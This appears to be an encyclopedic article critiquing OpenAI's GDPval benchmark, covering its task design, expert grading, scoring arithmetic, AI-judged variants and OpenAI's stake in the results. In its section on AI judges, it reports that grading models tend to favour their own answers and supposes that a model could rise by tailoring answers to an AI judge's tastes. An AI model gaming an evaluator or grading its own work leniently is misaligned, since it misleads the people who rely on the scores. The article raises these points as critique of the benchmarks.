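# Criticisms of GDPval, OpenAI's Test of AI on Professional Tasks

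## What does GDPval test, and what has OpenAI reported?

GDPval is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 25 September 2025. Each of its 1,320 tasks is to produce something that people in one of 44 occupations make at a computer, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Professionals then compare the AI's version with a human expert's. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, because OpenAI picked the occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP.

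In September 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its newest model in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Critics dispute that these scores show AI can do most professional desk work at least as well as an experienced professional. They argue that the tasks have neater instructions than real work and leave no room for questions or revision, and that the grades depend partly on the graders' taste. They also object that OpenAI designed a test of its own products, and that readers mistake a win rate for the share of jobs that AI could do.

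### Choosing the occupations

In *GDPval*, the paper OpenAI published with the test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) first selected every sector that accounted for more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The nine sectors were real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail trade, wholesale trade and information.

OpenAI looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Total wages are pay multiplied by the number of workers, so GDPval includes large occupations, such as counter clerks and order clerks, alongside well-paid ones, such as lawyers and financial managers. To decide which occupations were mainly digital, OpenAI took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled each task as digital or not.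 An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, after weighting each task by its frequency, importance and relevance.

Some occupations that few people would call desk jobs meet that threshold, including registered nurses, recreation workers and supervisors of police detectives. For these occupations, GDPval covers only the work done on a computer.

OpenAI assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, so private detectives are listed under retail trade. Retail has only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

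### Writing and checking the tasks

OpenAI then recruited people who had worked in each occupation for at least four years. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten qualified, and those who did had an average of 14 years of experience.

Each expert wrote tasks with two parts, a request and a deliverable. The request often includes reference files such as spreadsheets, photographs or audio recordings. The deliverable is the finished work requested. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it is either a real piece of work or something constructed to resemble one. AI models have to beat this human deliverable.

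OpenAI's models then screened each task and flagged possible problems, such as a request that looked like five minutes' work, though the expert who wrote the task could ignore the flags. A generalist reviewer next checked that the task met the project's rules. A second reviewer, from the same occupation as the expert, judged whether the task was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer exchanged comments with the expert until the task passed. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average. Checking the context makes the test fair, since a model cannot fail for lack of information it wasn't given. But it also means the test doesn't measure how well a model finds out what it needs to know, which many professionals would recognise as part of their job.

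The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation. OpenAI published five for each occupation, with their reference files. The headline results come from these 220 tasks, called the gold subset.

The GDPval paper is less clear than it should be about how long its tasks take. In the body, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 7 hours for an expert. Their summary tables give means of 9.49 hours for the gold subset and 8.63 for the full set, while their cost analysis uses 404 minutes, or about 6.7 hours, for the same gold subset. All these figures come from experts' reports of their own time, which reviewers checked, so the averages may differ only because they combine the reports in different ways. The medians, 5 hours in the gold subset and 4 in the full set, are probably a better guide, because a few very long tasks raise the means. One of these took 605 hours, or about fifteen weeks of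 full-time work.

### From request to verdict

For example, one of the project's experts, a lead industrial engineer, described a group of manufacturing redesign tasks. Each request specifies the components and blocks the design has to use and comes with detailed drawings that give precise measurements. A good answer accounts for visibility and how far workers have to walk.

The model receives all of this in a single prompt. It can run code and search the web, but it cannot ask the plant manager whether clear sight lines matter more than short walks. It submits its files once, without feedback on a draft. A grader from the same occupation then reviews the request, the drawings and the unlabeled competing deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. The grader can call a tie and has to justify the choice in writing. A comparison takes more than an hour on average.

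In the September 2025 results, models lost comparisons most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok, the models from Google and xAI, often left out a promised file or ignored the reference data. A redesign that ignored the measurements in the drawings would probably lose for that reason. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, lost mainly because of bad formatting, so a correct plan on a garbled slide could also lose.

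A single grade is weak evidence of a model's performance, because the model's answers vary between runs and graders sometimes disagree (two graders of the same deliverable agree about 71% of the time). Patwardhan and colleagues therefore ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which gives nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across the gold subset.

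Two common scores summarise these verdicts. Suppose that, of the nine verdicts on the redesign task, four favour the model, two are ties and three favour the engineer. The win rate counts only the four wins, giving 44%. The win-or-tie rate adds the two ties, giving 67%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the win rate by default and offers the other as an option, but OpenAI's announcements lead with the win-or-tie rate.

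Counting ties together with wins puts parity with the experts above 50%. A model as good as the experts would win as often as it lost, so its win-or-tie rate would be 50% plus half the share of ties. If 14% of comparisons ended in ties, parity would be at 57%. A model can therefore score slightly above 50% on OpenAI's preferred measure and still lose to the experts more often than it wins.

The paper uses the terms loosely. In the cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of outright wins and give GPT-5 39.0%. Yet CoinGeek, a news site, reported at the time that GPT-5 had won or drawn in 38.8% of tasks. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the "win rate" column includes ties.

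### The scores since September 2025

The first round covered seven models: four from OpenAI, plus Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. It did best on layout and visual polish and led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and led on plain text. Scores were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks grew longer.

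In *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, the paper's first author, told Axios that OpenAI finally had "a way to measure how our models perform in the real world". The headline overstated the result, since the human expert won outright 52.4% of the time and Claude won or tied the other 47.6%. The improvement over time was more striking than the scores themselves. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, and GPT-5, released about a year later, scored three times as much.

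The later figures in this table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and from the GPT-5.5 announcement.

| Model | Date of report | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | by February 2026 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
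| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

With GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models moved past parity with human professionals, however ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer, won about 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%.

The next gain, 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, is harder to interpret because OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting. Patwardhan and colleagues had already found that more reasoning effort raises GDPval scores, so some of the gain may come from the setting. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.9 points more, and both of the newer Pro versions scored below the standard ones. If OpenAI still collects nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, chance alone would shift a score in this range by close to a percentage point, and by more after accounting for the similarity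 of verdicts on the same task, so differences of one or two points near the top of the table mean little.

When OpenAI launched its next model, its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) left out the share of wins or ties against human experts and instead gave scores on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those scores are Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rate competitors by their results against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship that July, scored 1,748, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and well ahead of GPT-5.5 at 1,494. Under the usual Elo formula, Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that graders would prefer its work about four times in five. So models were still improving at these tasks after the score against human experts had levelled off. But an Elo rating does not by itself show how often a model would beat a professional.

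Patwardhan and colleagues had already listed the lack of an upper limit among GDPval's advantages, reasoning that stronger models could one day replace the human experts as the baseline.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no row for GDPval, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) also pointed out. OpenAI instead reported results on tests such as Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional workflows in 55 fields and on which Astra scored 59.3%. As of Astra's launch, the latest official wins-or-ties figure for GDPval was 84.9%, from April 2026. A newer figure may well exist, since on 2 December 2026 Newsroom America listed a piece of OpenAI research, tagged GDPval and GPT-6, that linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in business use.

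### The limits that OpenAI conceded

Many criticisms of GDPval also appear in OpenAI's own release-day documents. Patwardhan and colleagues call the dataset a limited first cut of knowledge work. They excluded manual labour and any task that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up on the job and seldom write down. They also excluded work that requires proprietary software, access to personal data or communication between people.

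OpenAI also acknowledged that GDPval's format leaves out parts of real work. The model gets the full context in the prompt and submits once, whereas in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. OpenAI gave the example of a lawyer, who might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and who would then revise the brief after the client had read it. The company added that most jobs are more than a list of tasks that someone could write down.

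OpenAI conceded less about grading. The paper's limitations section covers the cost of hiring human experts as graders and the weaknesses of the automated grader, an AI model that makes the comparison in their place. It treats the subjectivity of the human verdicts as an advantage, because professionals care about style and format. It does not list as a limitation that OpenAI runs a test that its own models take.

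OpenAI presented GDPval as a beginning. Axios referred to the tasks as GDPval-v0, and OpenAI promised later versions with more occupations, more interaction and more ambiguity. Seven months later, OpenAI was still describing the test as well-specified work across 44 occupations, and none of its announcements from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra includes a score on an interactive version. The "v2" in GDPval-AA v2 refers to Artificial Analysis' variant of the test. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new benchmark, *LifeVal*, but it does not replace GDPval because it measures how well AI helps people with everyday matters such as finding childcare or dealing with government paperwork.

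## Does a fully specified, one-shot task stand in for real work?

GDPval's critics make three complaints about the format of its tasks, often without separating them. The first is that the brief is complete, so the model never has to find out what the job is. The second is that the model submits once, without feedback or a chance to revise. The third is that the task leaves out the surrounding workplace, including irrelevant files, company policies, colleagues and clients. Vaguer prompts would address only the first complaint.

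In September 2025, within days of GDPval's release, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* said that models seemed to succeed when they had a dataset, clear requirements and formatting guidelines. They appeared to do less well in occupations that involve working out what a client wants but hasn't said. The article added that self-contained projects leave out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and gradually earning a client's trust.

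Brand and Burnham (2026) raise the complaint about revision in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, pointing out that people often go back and forth to settle goals and give feedback. They also think GDPval is less realistic than it could be because it supplies only the information a task needs.

### The complete brief

OpenAI itself tested how GPT-5 handled less detailed prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, measured in tokens, the chunks of text that models process. They cut directions to specific data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting expectations, so GPT-5 had to work these out. For instance, it might be asked for a sales forecast without being told which sheet of a workbook held last year's figures.

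Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts than on the long ones because it struggled to work out the context. The paper shows the drop in a chart but doesn't give a number for it in the text. The results for long and short prompts can be compared with each other, but not with GPT-5's headline score of 38.8%, because OpenAI ran the experiment on an earlier version of the gold subset.

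This supports the critics, but the test favored the human experts, who had written the tasks and so knew everything the short prompts left out. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report giving the short prompts to other professionals, who might have struggled too. GPT-5 also couldn't ask for clarification, which most people do when a request is vague. But the test was easier than office work in one respect, because some of what the prompts omitted was still in the reference files. In an office, only a colleague might know it.

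GDPval's defenders can point out that graders rated 89% of the gold subset as well-specified, meaning the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail they would expect in real work. Graders called 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. If the prompts were far tidier than real requests, graders should have called more of them overspecified. A technology lawyer who worked on the project also praised the legal tasks for their "ambiguous fact patterns".

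These ratings are good evidence that the prompts resemble written instructions professionals would recognise, but weaker evidence about the work that comes before anyone writes instructions, such as the client conversation in OpenAI's example of a lawyer. The graders also saw only tasks that had already passed OpenAI's check for missing context.

Unlike GDPval, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) builds incomplete instructions into the test. Surge sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing them gaps in their models' abilities. The tax edition, released in October 2026, has 50 assignments and 1,789 files. In one assignment, a silo-services company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, which may affect where it owes tax.

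Another assignment involves Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but a sale after August 2027 would not. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify that deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time. A fully specified brief would have asked for any deadlines, which might have eliminated the difference between the two models.

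The best model on the tax test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. That is far below GDPval's scores, but the two tests use different standards. On the tax test, an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the assignment's criteria, while GDPval's graders only judge whether the model's work is at least as good as one person's. Anna's case supports the critics better than the pass rate does, because the client's question is answered correctly and the client is still badly advised.

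### One submission and no feedback

It is less clear whether the lack of revision makes the models look better or worse than they would in real work. GDPval never tests whether a model can use criticism to improve a draft, but it also withholds help that any employee would get. People who use AI at work also still mostly use it for part of a task rather than delegating the whole task, according to polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

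Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged the handicap in a footnote to their cost analysis. They had assumed that a professional would keep asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one was satisfactory, and that every attempt had the same chance of success. They wrote that the second assumption penalises GPT-5 too heavily, because the professional would adjust the prompt to fix the errors.

Another OpenAI experiment suggests how much some of these errors matter. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which anyone who opened the file would notice. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors also fell,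 but only from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 made these gains without feedback on any particular draft, so a manager's comments would probably have improved the work further.

The best evidence on how useful a single attempt is comes from software. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and the fixes are checked by automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what code a project accepts, from three of the projects that the benchmark draws on. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

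Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed those tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug.

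So a model can score well on a benchmark with work that a real reviewer would send back. But the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after review. METR did not claim that the gap shows a limit on what the models can do, and thought that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

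METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which uses an AI model as its grader. The parallel with OpenAI's own GDPval is looser because professionals grade it. But those professionals pick the better of two finished files, even if it still needs revision, whereas a maintainer decides whether one piece of work is ready to use.

Revision probably matters more on long tasks, where a colleague would have more chances to catch a mistake early. GDPval scores are lower on longer tasks, which fits this idea. A personal notes page, *Expert Parity Trajectory*, gives win rates of 45–56% on tasks under two hours and 25–37% on those over eight hours, read from a chart in the GDPval paper. It doesn't say which models these ranges cover, so they are only a rough guide. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in other ways, such as requiring more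 files or more complicated formats, so the decline doesn't prove that the lack of feedback is the cause.

### The missing workplace

OpenAI defended GDPval's realism by contrasting its reference files with the simple text prompts of traditional benchmarks. The files are an advance, but the tasks include few of them. About a third of the tasks have no reference file, and the median task in the gold subset has one, compared with 30 for the median assignment in Surge's tax test.

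The contents are also cleaner than usual. OpenAI told contributors to leave out personal and confidential information, and any that slipped through was replaced with what Patwardhan and colleagues call realistic, fictional data. Brand and Burnham suspect that such cleaning tends to simplify the material. They also note that the tasks are not tied to any company's policies, processes or strategy, which an employee would have to keep in mind.

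The web is the only untidy source that models have to search in GDPval, and it can give them information that the human experts didn't have. More than half of the tasks call for research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One of these is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts it today can look up what happened, which the human expert could not do.

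Comparing GDPval with two other tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed might suggest whether a messier setting lowers scores. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, built APEX-Agents from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each APEX-Agents task is placed in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham's figures for the three tests are as follows.

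| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Experts devised them | Experts devised them to be hard for models | Real freelance projects |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Usual output | Text and office files | Mostly text answers | Video, 3D models, design and audio |
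| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of criteria | Experts compare with human work |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Models did worst on the RLI, even though it is as tidy as GDPval. Scale AI describes its projects as self-contained, with a clear brief. Freelancers assembled them, and reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete. Clutter and vague instructions therefore can't explain the 70-point gap between the two tests, so the bottom row doesn't by itself show that scores fall as tests become more like real work.

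The medium is a more likely explanation. One RLI project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Models are generally weaker at this kind of work than at text. Even within GDPval, results vary widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 14% on plain text. The tasks also differ between file types, so the format may not be the whole cause, but gaps this large can arise without any change in messiness.

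The models tested in the RLI also had poor tools. Some worked on a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they used free substitutes. The first evaluations allowed only an hour per project. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the organisers extended the limit and installed more software, so the early restrictions were not the main problem.

APEX-Agents has the clutter, but it differs from GDPval in almost every other respect. Its tasks were made harder with the help of AI models. Its agents must also manage 79 tools, and Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better if they could just write code. To isolate the effect of clutter, someone would have to run the same tasks twice, once with only the relevant files and once with everything else in the folder. OpenAI's shortened-prompt experiment made this kind of comparison, but it changed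 the brief rather than the files.

Scores on the RLI have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines its main measure as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, similar to GDPval's win-or-tie rate. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, so a large gap between the two tests remains even for the same model.

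The July round also changed the rule about revision. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026), a second AI agent now plays a demanding client. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. It is hard to tell how much the loop helped, because the models were also newer and had up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the others, and export controls ended its run after 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would be 14.6%.

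The same update casts doubt on length as an explanation for the low scores. Unlike in GDPval, the time a project took a human did not predict how hard it was for the models. A model that can handle a long spreadsheet task can apparently still fail at a short animation.

Epoch AI has come closer to testing the workplace by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is a single research group with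 unusual work, so an insurer or a hospital might get different results. Still, these models rank at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and they fell short on tasks that an employer needed done.

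## Can the expert grading and OpenAI's role in the test be trusted?

OpenAI hired professionals to grade GDPval by giving their opinion of which file is better. Critics distrust both the graders' opinions and OpenAI itself.

### How often graders disagree

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number, H. It is 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

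agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they pick the same winner, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. The experts averaged 70.8%. Two graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so the experts did much better than chance but still disagreed often. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

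Easy cases raise the 71% agreement rate somewhat. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders rarely preferred. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who never opened the files but each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered them less suitable because a loss, a tie and a win form an ordered scale, but some versions of these statistics are designed for ordered scales.

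Disagreement doesn't necessarily make the models' scores too high. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently gets slightly under 18% of comparisons wrong. Two graders would then agree about 71% of the time, as the real ones did. A model that deserved to win 33% of its comparisons would keep 82% of those wins and gain 18% of the comparisons it should have lost:

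0.33 × 0.82 + 0.67 × 0.18 ≈ 0.39

By the same calculation, a model that deserved 87% would score only 74%, because independent errors pull every score towards 50%. The observed scores in this example are close to those of GPT-5 (38.8%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (74.1%). Errors of this kind would therefore have raised the scores of the models in OpenAI's first round and lowered those of the stronger models that followed, so they can't explain why recent scores are so high.

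The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Under its assumptions, no model could score above 82%, yet OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. That figure includes ties, and later graders may have agreed more often. Some disagreements between graders may also not be errors. If one lawyer prefers a short memo and another prefers a thorough one, their clients probably differ too, and the memo has no single correct score.

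More graders would reduce the effect of independent errors if OpenAI took a majority vote. Three graders who each err 18% of the time would reach a wrong majority only about 8% of the time. OpenAI instead counts each verdict separately, so more graders would make the score steadier, but their errors would still pull it towards 50%. Neither method would correct a bias that most graders shared, such as a preference for the better-looking of two files regardless of content.

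### Do graders reward polish?

The best-known evidence that graders favor good formatting is that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text. The Decoder reported that Claude also won 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, and that GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. According to The Decoder, neat formatting and strong visuals were probably swaying graders even where the content was no better. PDFs, Excel files and a mixed "other" category make up more than 80% of deliverables, so such a bias could raise the overall scores considerably.

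However, Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. One plain-text task asks for an email answering a question about a government savings plan. Human experts may be harder to beat at writing such an email than at building a spreadsheet.

Comparing two models on the same file type avoids this problem, because both did the same tasks. Claude beat GPT-5 on every type except plain text, where GPT-5 led by eight points. Claude's overall lead therefore came from the formats where appearance matters most. That fits The Decoder's explanation, although Claude may also have built better spreadsheets.

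OpenAI's test of a formatting prompt, which raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points, is closer to an experiment. But the prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was complete and to avoid padding, and OpenAI had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. Better formatting may therefore account for only part of the gain.

The graders' written reasons are more reassuring. Patwardhan and colleagues read them, chose three broad categories and had an AI model sort all the reasons into these. The table, calculated from figures in the paper's conference version, shows how the faults listed for each model divide among the categories.

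| | Missed instructions | Formatting or unusable files | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 18% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 65% | 26% | 9% |

Most of the missed instructions involved missing files, sections or charts, which have little to do with taste. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. They dropped that statement from the conference version, where missed instructions are the largest category of failure for GPT-5 too.

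These reasons only explain why models lost. The paper has no similar table for wins, so they don't settle the worry that polish helped models win. Graders may also have overlooked factual errors, since a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing chart. Their first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with the 404 minutes an expert needed to do the work.

Some graders could probably tell which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Recognizing a model's work could have led graders to score it lower if they distrust AI or higher if they are enthusiastic about it, so the overall effect on the scores is hard to say.

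OpenAI has published little about what it told graders to look for, except that it asked them which deliverable better fulfilled the request. Brand and Burnham could not find out what, if anything, OpenAI did to get graders to judge as a paying customer would rather than by superficial qualities. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, tells its evaluators to take the view of a reasonable client.

Clients reasonably care how a slide deck looks, so some reward for polish is legitimate. OpenAI could measure the size of that reward by putting both deliverables into the same plain template and having experts grade them again. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such test.

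### AI models as judges

Few outsiders could afford to repeat the human grading. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first review costs $86 on average, based on median wages. At that price, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000. People who run GDPval themselves therefore use AI judges, which have their own biases.

OpenAI offers an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, the two deliverables and a list of criteria written by human experts, and it picks the deliverable it judges better. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than human graders agreed with one another. Random choices would agree with human graders 50% of the time, so the automated grader's margin over chance is only about three quarters of the humans' margin.

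The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it assessed work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, such as those that required internet access or software in a language other than Python. OpenAI recommends human experts over the automated grader.

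The most widely quoted AI-judged scores come from GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. Brand and Burnham write that the original version used Gemini 3 Pro to compare models' work head to head. It included no human work, so it could rank the models but not show how they compared with professionals.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about the use of AI at work, criticized GDPval-AA in April 2026. *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated report on his X post, quotes him as calling the test "not a good benchmark" that "needs to stop being reported". By then the judge was Gemini 3.1, and Mollick complained that having it assess other models' answers to public questions "tells us nothing".

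That claim is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI's automated grader can predict experts' preferences to some extent. But when Gemini is the only judge, a model could rise in the rankings by giving answers that Gemini tends to rate highly. Developers could also train their models on the public questions, which could distort OpenAI's headline scores too, since they are based on the same 220 tasks.

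Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the single judge with a rotating panel in June and set human performance at 1,000 on the Elo scale. The test then made up 20% of the firm's Intelligence Index, more than any other component. Mollick was still unconvinced, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), because the judges were still AI models and it was unclear what the human rating was based on.

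The human rating looks doubtful. GPT-5.5 scored 1,531 in June, 531 points above the human experts. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning more than 95% of comparisons with them, but OpenAI reported that the same model won or tied only 84.9%. The two firms ran the model differently, so the AI judges may not explain the whole gap, but the rating is a poor substitute for asking professionals.

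Artificial Analysis has since changed the test again. Version 2.1 draws one judge for each comparison from three models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judge sees the two submissions labelled A and B. The firm now anchors the scale to a DeepSeek model instead of human performance, and it no longer includes the test in its index.

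Claude Opus 5.5 leads the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page with a score of 1,866, and nine of the top 15 entries are Anthropic's. Anthropic's judge on the grading panel may favour Anthropic's models, but self-preference can't be the main reason for the rankings. Models from Meta and Kimi, which have no judge on the panel, are within 10 points of first place, and OpenAI has no model in the top 15 despite having a judge.

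### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI sells AI models to businesses, and a test on which those models match professionals helps it sell them. Critics therefore object to OpenAI choosing the tasks, hiring the graders and publishing the scores. OpenAI might have favoured its own models over its competitors', or made AI in general look better than people.

The September 2025 results are good evidence that OpenAI didn't favour its own models. OpenAI published them even though Claude Opus 4.1 came first, almost nine points ahead of GPT-5. But they don't rule out the possibility that the test overrates all AI models. OpenAI benefits from any result that makes AI look ready for professional work, whichever company's model comes first.

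One error in the paper favored the models. In the first version, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks", although the figure in the preceding sentence was 47.6%. They changed this to "just under half" in the conference version. The error is weak evidence of a deliberate slant, because it could easily have been left over from an earlier draft and any reader could catch it by looking at the number.

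OpenAI's choice of occupations also depended on how GPT-4o, one of its own models, had labelled their tasks, and some occupations only just qualified. Counter and rental clerks had a digital share of 64%, against a threshold of 60%. GPT-4o had labelled answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital work. If it had labelled either task as manual, the share would have fallen to about 57% and the occupation would have been excluded. Labels like these make GDPval's coverage of the economy look broader, but there is no obvious reason they would raise a model's win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that their digital measure agreed with an established economic classification of tasks.

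The screening of submitted tasks by OpenAI's models probably mattered less, since people made the final decisions.

Differences in how OpenAI ran the models are a more serious problem for comparisons between companies. OpenAI gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and preinstalled software libraries, but ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they used the apps because these handled files better and they wanted the best performance from each model. This evidently worked for Claude. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply files they had promised, and some of those failures may have been due to the apps. The first version of the paper described this arrangement only for Claude, and the conference version extended the explanation to Gemini and Grok.

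OpenAI has kept 1,100 of the 1,320 tasks private. This stops other developers from training on them, but OpenAI could use them to prepare its own models for the very similar public tasks. Nothing in the paper suggests that it has done so, but outsiders can't check. They can inspect the 220 public tasks, which is how Brand and Burnham found the ones with outdated assumptions.

OpenAI also took precautions with the grading. None of the paper's authors did any grading or produced any of the human work. OpenAI paid the graders, who were contractors, at least $40 an hour. Their pay did not depend on how the models did, so they had little to gain by favouring a model, even when they could recognise one.

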